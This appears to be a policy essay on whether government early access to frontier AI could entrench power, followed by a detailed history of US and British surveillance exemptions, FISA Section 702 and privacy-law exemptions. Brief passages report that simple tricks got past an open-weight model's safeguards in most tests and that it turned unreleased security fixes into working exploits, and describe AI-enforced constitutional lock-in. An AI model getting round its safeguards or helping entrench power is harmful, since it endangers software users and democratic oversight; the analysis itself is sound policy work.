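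Secret expertise increases intelligence agencies' power more gradually. Once officials classify the reasons for calling a model dangerous, anyone who wants to dispute them needs a security clearance. Leicht thinks the agencies will then say only they have the knowledge and secure buildings to do the work, and each new task will strengthen their claim to the next. The NSA director helps decide which models are covered, which gives the agencies an early advantage.

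AI companies might oppose all this, but they depend on the state's goodwill. Leicht says the dependence is mutual, because the government needs the companies for its strategic edge and for the stock market. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI need official approval for the customers on their restricted programmes. A company that needs this approval has a good reason not to antagonise the government, and may even welcome rules that hurt its competitors. Forethought lists lobbying for such rules, buying up chips and sabotaging rivals among the ways a leading developer could extend a temporary lead.

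### From a short lead to lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could make extreme forms of lock-in possible. They consider a feature of society locked in when people were notably uncertain how it would turn out and the range of likely outcomes then becomes much narrower. The feature need not stay exactly the same afterwards.

The philosopher William MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) how a short hold on power could become a long one. In his example, the leaders of a world government can keep power for 10 years, use that time to secure their power for another 20, and use those 20 to secure it for another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

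Whether an advantage lasts depends on whether each term in office makes the next one safer. Suppose a ruling group has a 20% chance of losing power in every term. Its chance of surviving ten terms is about 11%. If it instead uses each term to halve the risk in the next, its chance of never losing power is about 65%. The two cases look the same in the first term, which is one reason entrenchment is hard to recognise early.

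MacAskill also describes how rulers could enforce a constitution after they died. They would train an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of upholding it, give that AI control over the police and armed forces, and store copies in several places. They or their successors would periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. No existing AI could do this. He also thinks that self-accelerating AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If the leader's doubling time fell from three months to one while its rivals still took 6.5 months to catch up, the formula would give the leader an advantage of about 90 times instead of 4.5.

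Lock-in isn't always bad, and MacAskill gives the American founders' liberal values as a possible example. In 2025 he also listed Hungary among the countries whose leaders had recently succeeded in entrenching themselves, but Viktor Orbán lost office in 2026.

### What works against a permanent lead

Foreign competition is probably the strongest force against a lasting advantage. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that it narrowed the overall gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. According to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), GLM-5.3 came out in August. That was four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. American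 rules can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, although the Chinese government could.

Commercial pressure also helps erode a state's advantage. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models were fast enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. An American order can't cut off customers who have switched to open-weight models. A developer also has only a few months to earn back its costs before a rival overtakes its best model, so a long delay is expensive. This gives companies a motive to resist restrictions as well as to please officials, and it's hard to say which will prove stronger.

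This competition also arms criminals. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's own experiment was also worrying. In it, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes a June warning from allied intelligence agencies to mean that they no longer think anyone can keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. If that is right, the state's exclusive access to hacking tools, and the protection it was supposed to provide, will be short-lived.

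Leaks have mattered mainly as a source of information. CNBC's account of the customer approvals came from two unnamed people, and the public learned from the press about the NSA's request to pause cryptography research. Leaks like these don't give anyone a better model, but they let critics challenge arrangements they would not otherwise have heard of.

AI models improve faster than courts rule. Four months after Protect Democracy requested the White House framework, no court had ruled on the government's refusal. By then, according to Raschka's figures, the public could download a model better than any closed model on sale at the time of the request. A judge can do little about a lead that has already ended, but can strike down the rules behind it if they are still in force.

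### The reversals of 2026

Officials backed down several times in 2026. Leicht calls the gains marginal but credits David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, with helping to shorten the planned preview from 90 days to 30. With a three-month doubling time, that cut reduced the advantage from a factor of 2 to 1.26. The June export controls lasted less than three weeks. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it.

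Leicht argues that such moves begin as overreach, shrink under criticism and leave something behind. The record mostly supports him. The public regained access to the models, but the review procedure stayed secret and under the same officials' control. One exception is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that Leicht says has recovered after it seemed near its end. In September it published its own assessment of GLM-5.3, so at least some official expertise remains open to challenge.

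The November midterms were another small test. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, five months after the executive branch gained first access to frontier models. Any advantage this access gave the president's party wasn't enough to keep its majorities. This is weak evidence against entrenchment, because there is no public sign that the party's campaigns had any such access, five months is a short time, and the president wasn't on the ballot.

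From January, committees under the other party's control can demand documents that the White House has refused to publish. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would need President Trump's signature.

### What entrenchment would require

For early access to turn into entrenchment, four conditions would have to hold together:

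1. The government keeps renewing its lead, or lengthens it, as new models appear.
2. Its opponents can't get a close substitute from a foreign developer, an open-weight release or a rival company.
3. It turns the lead into something that lasts longer than a model, such as control of courts, election rules, personal records or obedient military systems.
4. Courts, legislators, companies and voters fail to undo this, or act too late.

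The first condition partly holds in the United States, because officials have an arrangement to see each new model early, although developers can formally decline. The second doesn't hold while people can download models about three months behind the best commercial ones, but that could change quickly if the US government restricted open weights and China stopped publishing them. There is no public evidence that the third holds. The fourth looked doubtful after November, though the courts have been slow.

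Leicht's stable lockdown is therefore possible but would take far more control than any government has now. It would also need to last through several generations of models, each of which gives rivals another chance. A government that wants lasting power could more easily use a temporary lead, or the fear of a dangerous model, to obtain a permanent legal power. Models go out of date within months, while an exemption in a statute can survive for decades, as the history of wiretapping law shows.

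## Wiretapping and bulk interception: exemptions closed and reopened

American presidents have claimed a national security exemption from wiretapping law since 1940. Congress wrote the exemption into a statute in 1968, repealed it in 1978 and brought much of it back in 2008. In Britain, ministers used a comparable power for years without telling Parliament. Much of the record is now public, so these cases are better evidence than the recent AI laws of how exemptions survive and what ends them.

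### The 1968 disclaimer

The Supreme Court's 1937 decision in *Nardone* should have stopped federal agents from tapping telephones. But government lawyers decided that the 1934 law forbade only intercepting a message and then revealing it, so agents could listen as long as nobody outside the government heard the result. In May 1940 President Roosevelt secretly authorised taps on people suspected of subversion. He asked his attorney general to keep the taps to a minimum and to limit them to foreigners as far as possible. In 1946 a new attorney general drafted a renewal without that request, and President Truman approved it, widening the exemption without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

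In 1967 the Supreme Court held that a wiretap counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The next year Congress passed Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, which required police to get a judge's warrant before tapping a phone. One clause, 18 U.S.C. 2511(3), provided that nothing in the law limited the president's constitutional power to gather foreign intelligence, or to act against any "clear and present danger to the structure or existence of the Government".

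The Nixon administration read this disclaimer as permission. Three members of a radical group in Michigan were facing trial for conspiring to destroy government property, and one was also charged with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor. Prosecutors admitted that agents had overheard him on a wiretap that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved without a warrant. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to hand over the recordings, and lawyers usually call the appeal the Keith case after him.

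In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled against the government 8–0. Justice Lewis Powell, a Nixon appointee, wrote that the disclaimer gave the president no new power, because Congress had only declined to say what power he had. The question therefore fell under the Constitution, which required a warrant before agents could tap a domestic group. The government had argued that judges knew too little about security to assess such requests, and that warrant applications would leak. Powell answered that judges handle sensitive and complicated matters all the time. He added that if senior officers can't explain a threat to a judge, one may doubt that they have good grounds for the tap.

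The Court expressly declined to decide what presidents could do about foreign powers and their agents, so officials could still avoid the warrant requirement by treating a case as foreign. The government dropped the prosecution rather than reveal its recordings.

### The 1978 Act and what it left out

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church examined the intelligence agencies' own files. It found that presidents of both parties had used a power they justified by national security to watch their critics and rivals. Three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams over thirty years, and the NSA had kept a watch list that included civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. The FBI had tapped Martin Luther King's phones and bugged his hotel rooms. At the 1964 Democratic convention, an FBI squad sent President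 Johnson's staff political reports drawn partly from a tap on King's room.

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which repealed the 1968 disclaimer and set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The chief justice chooses the court's judges, who sit in secret and usually hear only the government. To tap someone, officials had to show the court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency, the attorney general could start a tap at once and apply to the court within 24 hours, a limit Congress later extended to 72 hours and then a week. The attorney general needed no order for 15 days after a declaration of war.

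The Act made these procedures, together with Title III, the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance. The House had wanted "exclusive statutory means", which would have let a president argue that the Constitution gave him other means. The final text dropped the word "statutory" and made unauthorised surveillance by officials a crime.

The new court turned down only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications up to 2012, which suggests that it approved them almost automatically. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that, in a three-month sample, the government had substantially changed or withdrawn about a quarter of its requests after the court questioned them. Both figures probably fairly describe a court that corrects paperwork well but seldom hears from an opposing party.

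The exclusivity clause applied only to "electronic surveillance", which Congress defined narrowly. Interception abroad mostly fell outside that definition unless agents were targeting a particular American inside the United States. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs such collection. Agencies follow procedures signed by the attorney general, and no court approves the collection. The NSA has said it does most of its interception under the order alone.

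In 1978 a call between two Americans rarely left the country, so the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's definition of electronic surveillance protected most of what they said. By 2013 an American's email could cross an ocean because the provider kept a backup abroad. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden that year showed the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copying traffic between the overseas data centres of Google and Yahoo. Technology had widened the exemption, though Congress had never voted to leave such emails unprotected.

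### The warrantless programme of 2001

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without court orders when it suspected that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected Americans' phone and internet records in bulk.

John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote the legal opinion behind the programme. He argued that Congress had never clearly said it meant to restrict the president in matters of national security, although FISA's exclusivity clause did so. According to a 2009 report by the inspectors general of five agencies, he also failed to discuss FISA's provision allowing surveillance without a court order for the first 15 days of a war, which implies that even in wartime a president must eventually go to the court. The White House would not let the NSA's own lawyers,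 who knew FISA well, read the opinion, so they could not point out these flaws.

Yoo's successors found his reasoning badly flawed. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the programme. Bush renewed it without his certification, then changed parts of it after Comey and the FBI director prepared to resign. The Justice Department then argued instead that Congress had authorised the surveillance when it voted for military force against al-Qaeda, though that resolution did not mention surveillance.

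The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the administration's request. It had a draft before the November 2004 election, so voters chose a president without knowing about the interceptions. There is no sign that officials used the programme against the Democratic campaign.

The courts did little. A federal judge ruled the programme unlawful in 2006, and an appeals court threw the case out the next year because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the NSA had listened to them. One Islamic charity and its lawyers could, and a judge awarded the lawyers damages. An appeals court reversed that in 2012, because FISA lets victims sue any "person" who breaks it and Congress hadn't clearly included the government. Fisher (2024), in *Presidential Power in National Security*, puts most of the blame for illegal conduct after 2001 on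 the executive, but thinks it couldn't have lasted without "an acquiescent Congress and a compliant judiciary".

### Section 702

In July 2008 Congress closed the exemption and reopened it in the same Act. The Act declared that only an express statute could authorise surveillance outside FISA, which ruled out the theory that the vote for force had done so. It also made much of the interception programme lawful through a new Section 702, and gave the telephone companies that had helped the NSA immunity from lawsuits.

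*The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Section 702 lets the government target foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad, without a court order for each one. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court a certification, along with their rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the information. The court reviews the rules and approves them for up to a year, but never sees most of the targets. Officials can then direct American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications.

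Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If every target needed an individual order, each of the court's 11 judges would have to decide about 87 cases a day, including weekends. That is a good argument for having the court approve general rules instead of individual targets when the targets are foreigners overseas. The argument is weaker when the NSA stores Americans' messages to those foreigners and the FBI searches them for an American's name, which it can do without a warrant.

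An opinion from a secret court, published in 2023, showed that FBI staff had broken the rules on such searches more than 278,000 times. Congress had created the surveillance power to watch foreigners, but in one search an analyst looked for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, suspecting foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers thought that only eight of the search terms had enough connection with foreign activity to justify their use.

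Here too, few people could sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge 5–4 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications. The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants would receive notice and could challenge the law instead. But prosecutors had been reading the notice rule so narrowly that they weren't notifying defendants.

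Congress extended Section 702 for two years in April 2024. A House amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed on a 212–212 tie. Lawmakers instead wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into the statute, which CyberScoop counts among 56 changes made to answer critics.

The same 2024 law enlarged the set of companies that must help. The secret court had ruled that an unnamed firm, reportedly a data centre, wasn't a covered provider. Congress therefore added "any other service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Read literally, this covers an office landlord or a cleaning contractor with a key to the server room. The Justice Department promised to apply the definition only to the type of firm in that case, but would not say publicly what type that was. The promise does not bind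 later administrations. A Senate bill to narrow the definition was still pending in 2026.

The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The true numbers may be higher. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites press reports on a later secret opinion and writes that the FBI used a filtering tool to search the data without following the 2024 rules. After the Justice Department shut that tool down, the FBI turned to a similar one, and the NSA and CIA reportedly have their own. If these reports are correct, officials avoided a rule about "queries" by calling the same searches something else.

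### The lapse of 2026

The 2024 extension expired in April 2026. Conservative Republicans who wanted a warrant rule joined most Democrats in blocking a simple renewal, and Congress spent two months on short extensions. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) and the American radio station Michigan Public (2026) report these events.

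| Date in 2026 | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 17 April | Extended the law to 30 April, after five-year and 18-month renewals failed in the House |
| 29 April | The House passed a three-year renewal, 235–191, with tougher penalties for abuse but no warrant rule |
| 30 April | Passed a second short extension, 261–111 in the House |
| 5 June | The three-year renewal stalled in the Senate |
| 11 June | The House rejected an extension to 2 July, 218–198 |
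| 12 June | The law lapsed |

A compromise had seemed close until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats who normally support the agencies refused to vote for a renewal while he held the post, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that searches in the category covering American politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025 and that the FBI wouldn't explain why. The increase may have an innocent cause, such as more foreign attempts to hack politicians, but the public can't tell whether it does.

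The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. Under the 2008 Act's transition rules, an existing authorisation stays in force until it expires, and the court had approved a new one-year certification on 17 March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The Biden administration prepared for a lapse in the same way in 2024, which the ACLU, a civil liberties group, described as using "a secret court to unilaterally extend a mass spying program". Roll Call notes that nobody has tested the present arrangement in court. The Congressional Research Service points to a 2008 ruling in which the secret court upheld very similar wording, so a challenge would probably fail.

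The opinion that accompanied the March certification is still secret. EPIC, a privacy group, describes the order as the only legal document that allows the programme to continue. Senator Wyden says the opinion describes serious abuses affecting Americans. When senators took up the second extension, he obtained a letter from the Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat asking for the opinion to be published within 15 days. The administration ignored the request, according to his office's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*.

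The law also required officials to declassify the opinion within 180 days, or by mid-September. They had met that deadline the year before, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the previous opinion on 12 September (ODNI, 2025). In late November, Rijo (2026) reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that EPIC had sued to obtain the new one. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is withholding the opinion to hide misconduct. The delay could also come from a dispute over what to redact. Meanwhile, members of Congress are deciding whether to restore a power without being able to discuss in public how officials have used it.

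A week before the lapse, Cotton and Grassley (2026), the Republican chairmen of the Senate Intelligence and Judiciary Committees, asked the White House to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, in a "lawful and constitutional manner". Trump said he might sign one. An official then told The Washington Times (2026) that Trump wouldn't, because an order can't compel private companies to hand over data or protect them from lawsuits for doing so. The exclusivity clause, which didn't expire, was another obstacle. The companies were a check on the government because the NSA can't collect this data without them and they want a statute that gives them legal protection.

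The lapse also removed some protections. All of Title VII of FISA expired, including Section 704, which since 2008 had required agencies to get a court order before targeting an American abroad. Once existing orders run out, the main remaining rule appears to be the one in Executive Order 12333, which requires only the attorney general's approval.

In November the government asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits. It quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warning that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden has never felt so close to real reform. Negotiators hadn't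 reached an agreement by mid-November.

### Britain and the EU

Section 94 of Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give phone companies directions "of a general character" in the interests of national security. The companies had to obey and, if told to, keep the direction secret. The minister was supposed to show each direction to Parliament unless that would harm national security, an exception which made the requirement ineffective. From 1998 GCHQ used such directions to obtain records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for much of the population. MI5, the domestic security service, began doing the same in 2005.

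The government admitted this in November 2015, when it published a bill to replace the old powers. Privacy International, a London campaign group, had already brought a case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services. In October 2016 the tribunal ruled that the collection had breached the right to privacy for as long as it had been secret, because people couldn't know the rules and nobody adequately supervised the collection. The tribunal considered the collection lawful from the day of the admission.

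The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 repealed Section 94 but kept bulk collection, which now requires a warrant signed by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner. Ministers can also still give companies secret national security notices, with a commissioner's approval. Exposure therefore led to judicial approval and a published statute, but left the power almost intact.

An earlier case shows how a tribunal can narrow an exemption without seeing any secrets. In 2001 Norman Baker, a Liberal Democrat MP, used his right under data protection law to ask MI5 whether it held a file on him. MI5 would neither confirm nor deny it, citing a certificate from the Home Secretary that exempted it from answering such requests. The Information Tribunal quashed the certificate as unreasonably wide, since it let MI5 refuse even when an answer would do no harm. A new certificate required MI5 to consider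 each request separately and to have a reason for any refusal, though Baker still had no guarantee of learning anything.

The British tribunal also asked the European Union's top court whether EU law applied to Section 94. The government argued that it did not, because the EU treaties leave national security to each country. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17, October 2020), the court held that EU privacy law applies when a government orders a phone company to hand over data, because the order regulates how the company handles that data. It also ruled out general and indiscriminate transfer of everyone's records to the agencies.

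However, the court said the EU's privacy rules for communications don't apply when a state intercepts messages directly, without requiring anything from a company. This resembles the gap that Executive Order 12333 fills in the United States. In both places, an agency that uses its own equipment avoids rules that would apply if it needed a company's help. A spy agency that ran its own AI model instead of buying access to one would be in much the same position.

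In a related French case decided the same day, the EU court let governments facing a serious, genuine threat to national security order phone companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time. France's highest administrative court found in 2021 that the country faced such a threat, and the government has since renewed the order by decree every year, making the emergency exception the normal rule.

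### What closed exemptions and what reopened them

None of these exemptions closed before somebody exposed it. The telegram project ran for thirty years before exposure, the British collection of phone records for seventeen, and Bush's interceptions for four. Models stay at the frontier for a few months, so even four years of secrecy would cover several generations of them.

Exposure led to a ruling only where a court would hear the case, and this mattered more than how brave the judges were. The Keith defendants could challenge the tap because prosecutors had to disclose it in a criminal trial. Baker's right to ask for his file gave him a right to appeal. The British tribunal will hear people who merely suspect surveillance, and by 2016 the government had admitted the practice. American civil courts demanded proof that the plaintiff was a target, which is almost impossible to supply when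 the programme is secret.

FISA's exclusivity clause was clearly worded, but it achieved less than its drafters hoped, and the 2001 programme went ahead despite it. The clause did force Yoo to write an opinion that other Justice Department lawyers could see was wrong, which led to Comey's refusal. No official was prosecuted, although FISA made the conduct a crime. Because no one outside the programme could enforce the prohibition, it relied mainly on the consciences of the few people allowed to read the file.

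The government could reopen the exemptions without arguing publicly against the original rule. In 2001, an emergency prompted the change, and lawyers working in secret wrote the interpretation that justified it. Later changes redefined terms such as "provider" and "query". Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, quotes a speech in which Wyden warned of another piece of "secret law related to Section 702" that successive administrations have refused to declassify. Only people with clearance know what he means, and they are not allowed to disclose it.

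Expiry dates did more good than any single prohibition. Congress extended Section 702 without new limits in 2012, but the agencies had to accept some when it came up for renewal in 2018 and 2024. The exemption in the 1968 Act had no expiry date, and Congress removed it only after a scandal.

### Did secrecy and speed save lives?

Defenders of the 2001 programme say that FISA was too slow for the weeks after September 11. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, said the programme would have detected some of the hijackers. FISA's emergency procedure let officials start a tap before going to the court, but they first had to be confident that they could meet the court's standard, and that took paperwork. The delay was a respectable reason to ask Congress to change the law, but it doesn't explain why Bush waited years to ask, especially as Congress made other amendments to FISA at the administration's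 request within weeks of the attacks.

The inspectors general reported in 2009 that the programme had some value but generally played a limited part in the FBI's counterterrorism work, and that officials had trouble naming specific successes. A fuller version, declassified later, described an FBI study of tips from the NSA, which found that about 1.2% of those from 2001 to 2004 had made a significant contribution and none of those from the following year and a half had. Thousands of useless tips also took up time that agents could have spent on better leads.

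Section 702 has a stronger record. In 2014 the federal privacy oversight board found that it had contributed to well over a hundred terrorism arrests, but the board could find no case in which the bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference. The best-known success came in 2009, when the NSA read the email of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan and discovered a plot to bomb the New York subway. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader's office, quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that losing the authority would increase the risk to American forces.

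The government also says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the section. That shows how much officials use it, but not how much they would lose under stricter rules, since few reformers want to stop the NSA from reading foreigners' email. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the June lapse "clearly" posed no horrific risk, though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid.

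The current dispute is about searches for Americans' communications, where the argument that warrants would take too long is weak. At the 2025 rate of 7,413 searches, a warrant for every search would give each of the court's 11 judges about 13 applications a week, or more if the count missed some searches made with the filtering tools. Wyden's bill would exempt emergencies. The FBI's stronger objection is that many searches concern victims, such as a company that foreign hackers have broken into, and agents can't show probable cause against someone they don't suspect of anything. The 2024 amendment, which failed by one vote, would have allowed those searches with the victim's consent.

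## Privacy laws that exempt agencies and contractors

Besides wiretapping, governments learn about people from existing records such as arrest files, fingerprints and phone location histories. American privacy law limits what companies may do with many of these records. But federal agencies can exempt their own databases from much of that law, some contractors share their government customer's exemption, and agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a court order to get.

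### Exemptions that agencies write for themselves

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers files that federal agencies keep on individuals and look up by name or number. It lets people see their own file, ask for corrections and sue. Any record an agency uses to make a decision about someone must be accurate enough for the decision to be fair.

Two subsections of the Act, 5 U.S.C. 552a(j) and (k), let the head of an agency exempt a whole system of records from some of the Act's requirements. Subsection (j) applies to the CIA and to bodies whose main job is enforcing criminal law. Subsection (k) covers seven other categories, including classified files and some background checks, and allows exemptions from fewer requirements.

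| Duty under the Act | Can the CIA or criminal police escape it, under (j)? | Can an agency escape it under (k)? |
|---|---|---|
| Let people see and correct their file | Yes | Yes |
| Keep records accurate enough for fair decisions | Yes | No |
| Answer civil lawsuits | Yes, but courts disagree about how far | No |
| Limit disclosure to others | No | No |
| Keep no files on lawful speech without special authority | No | No |
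| Keep the records secure | No | No |

The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments. It then publishes a final rule with its reasons. No court or other agency has to approve the rule. This process is still more open than the one for waivers for federal AI systems, because anyone can read the rule and object to it. Agency officials report those waivers to the president's budget office.

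Objecting to an exemption or suing over it rarely helps. According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), most courts let agencies rely on a subsection (j) exemption when someone asks to see or correct a file, and some do so even when the agency's published reasons for the exemption don't fit that file. In 2012 a federal court in California let the border agency use an exemption the agency had issued after a man requested his records.

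The D.C. Circuit set one limit in *Tijerina v. Walters* (1987). The government argued that an agency could exempt itself from lawsuits over any breach of the Act, including breaches of duties from which the Act allowed no exemption. The court rejected this argument because accepting it would give agencies "license to defang completely the strict limitations on disclosure".

Nobody appears to publish a current total of exempt systems, although someone could compile one from the Federal Register. A single exemption can have a large effect. In August 2002 the Bureau of Prisons exempted its main system of inmate files from the duty to keep records accurate. According to the Justice Department, courts have since consistently dismissed prisoners' claims about false entries in those files.

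### The FBI's databases

On 31 January 2003 the FBI (2003) proposed to exempt the National Crime Information Center and two other systems from the accuracy duty. The center is a database of wanted people, missing people and stolen property that police officers check during traffic stops. The comment period closed on 3 March, and the Justice Department signed the final rule 11 days later without discussing any of the comments.

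The FBI gave two main reasons for the exemption in its final rule, *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2003). Investigators can't know in advance which information is accurate or will turn out to matter, and most records come from other agencies, whose work the FBI can't check.

The first reason is a good one for the FBI's investigative files, which the rule also covered, because an agent has to be able to write down a rumour before knowing whether it's true. But the agent can label it as a rumour, and the Act requires only as much accuracy as is reasonably necessary for fairness. The reason doesn't apply well to the crime database, because a warrant is either in force or it isn't.

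The second reason describes a real difficulty, since the database held over 39 million records and served more than 80,000 law enforcement agencies. But the FBI had run it under the accuracy duty for decades, as the ACLU (2003) and its allies pointed out in a letter asking the budget office to step in. If 1% of the records were wrong, police could act on 390,000 false entries.

An error in a police database can lead to an arrest. In 2004, a county sheriff's computer in Alabama showed a warrant for Bennie Herring that a court had withdrawn five months earlier. Officers arrested him and found drugs and a pistol. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that prosecutors could use the evidence because the mistake was careless, not deliberate. A national database can spread the same kind of mistake to every state.

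The FBI must still make reasonable efforts to ensure that a record is accurate before sending it outside the federal government, and it can't exempt itself from this narrower duty. In 2019 it proposed a wider set of exemptions for the crime database, which EPIC (2019) warned would increase errors and misuse. The final rule, the FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2020), adopted the proposal without changes.

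The FBI's biometric database, called Next Generation Identification, holds fingerprints, palm prints and mug shots, and can search faces. It also includes the fingerprints of people who only applied for a job or a licence. The bureau proposed exemptions for it in 2016, received more than 100 comments and made no substantive changes in the final rule, *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2017). The exemptions cover access, correction, accuracy and, for criminal records, lawsuits. The bureau can waive them "in its sole discretion".

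Critics had reason to care about accuracy because documents that the privacy group EPIC won in a lawsuit showed an error rate of up to 20% for face searches (*FBI Issues Final Rule on Biometric Database*, 2017). A wrong match is only a lead, but it may send detectives to an innocent person's door.

The FBI answered that people can get a copy of their criminal history and ask for corrections under separate regulations. It also said it generally waives the exemptions when complying wouldn't interfere with its work. The exemptions may therefore have less effect in practice than their wording suggests. But the Justice Department could change the separate regulations without asking Congress.

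The main argument for all these exemptions is that disclosure can ruin an investigation. A suspect who learned which agencies had looked up his fingerprints would know they were after him, and a file can identify an informant. These are good reasons to refuse a particular request, but they don't justify exempting an entire database. The Freedom of Information Act covers the same files and lets the FBI withhold law enforcement records only if releasing them would cause a listed harm, such as exposing a source. The FBI has worked under that narrower rule for decades.

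The need to protect informants doesn't explain the exemptions from the accuracy duty or from lawsuits. A judge can examine a sensitive file in private, as judges already do in freedom of information cases.

### Contractors that share the exemption

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) is one of America's strictest biometric laws. A private firm that wants someone's fingerprint or face scan must explain why in writing and get written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, protect it with reasonable care and never sell it. People can sue for $1,000 over a careless violation and $5,000 over a reckless one.

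The law's definition of a private entity excludes state and local agencies and the courts. Section 25(e) also exempts a contractor "when working for" such an agency. The legislators were mainly thinking about shops, since their findings mention finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias.

The need to collect fingerprints without consent justifies exempting contractors from the consent rule, but Section 25(e) exempts them from every duty in the law. A jail can't depend on a burglar's permission to take his fingerprints, and a firm that runs the jail's scanners needs the same freedom. The firm could still follow a destruction schedule and keep the prints secure, and it has no need to sell them.

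Courts have had to decide how much of a contractor's business the exemption covers. Cornerstone Services, which supports people with disabilities, recorded its employees' hours with a fingerprint clock. Tiara Thomas, a former employee, sued, alleging that Cornerstone had passed the prints to a payroll company without consent. Cornerstone received between 60% and 73% of its revenue from the state and argued that having a state contract exempted everything it did.

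An Illinois appeals court disagreed in April 2026 in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services, LLC* (NoticeRegistry, 2026). It ruled that a contractor with private business can still use the exemption, but only for conduct within the scope of its government work. Cornerstone complained that it would have to sort its staff into exempt and non-exempt groups. The court replied that the company could avoid this by asking for consent.

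An earlier decision on Navy Pier, a Chicago tourist attraction, is consistent with this reading. The court exempted the company that runs the pier because its only business is running it on behalf of a local public body. Federal judges have also read the clause narrowly. One held in 2025 that the exemption applies only if the violation is connected with the government work, and then let the railway Union Pacific take the question to the federal appeals court in Chicago (Wood, *Union Pacific Gets OK To Challenge BIPA Exemption Denial*, 2025). Another refused to dismiss a suit against a graduation photographer, because a company has to prove that it qualifies as a contractor (Bloomberg Law, *GradImages Stuck With Biometric Data Suit From Illinois Students*, 2025).

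These rulings stop a firm from using a small government contract to exempt its whole business from a privacy law. They do not protect someone whose face a contractor scans for the police, because the contract covers that scan.

About twenty states have general consumer privacy laws, which let people see their data, delete it or stop its sale. These laws usually exclude the government. Virginia's doesn't apply to state or local agencies, and Utah's also exempts contractors acting on their behalf. Part of the reason is that people shouldn't be able to delete records such as their tax debts. Some states, including Virginia, have a separate law for official records, so the exclusion doesn't always leave a gap.

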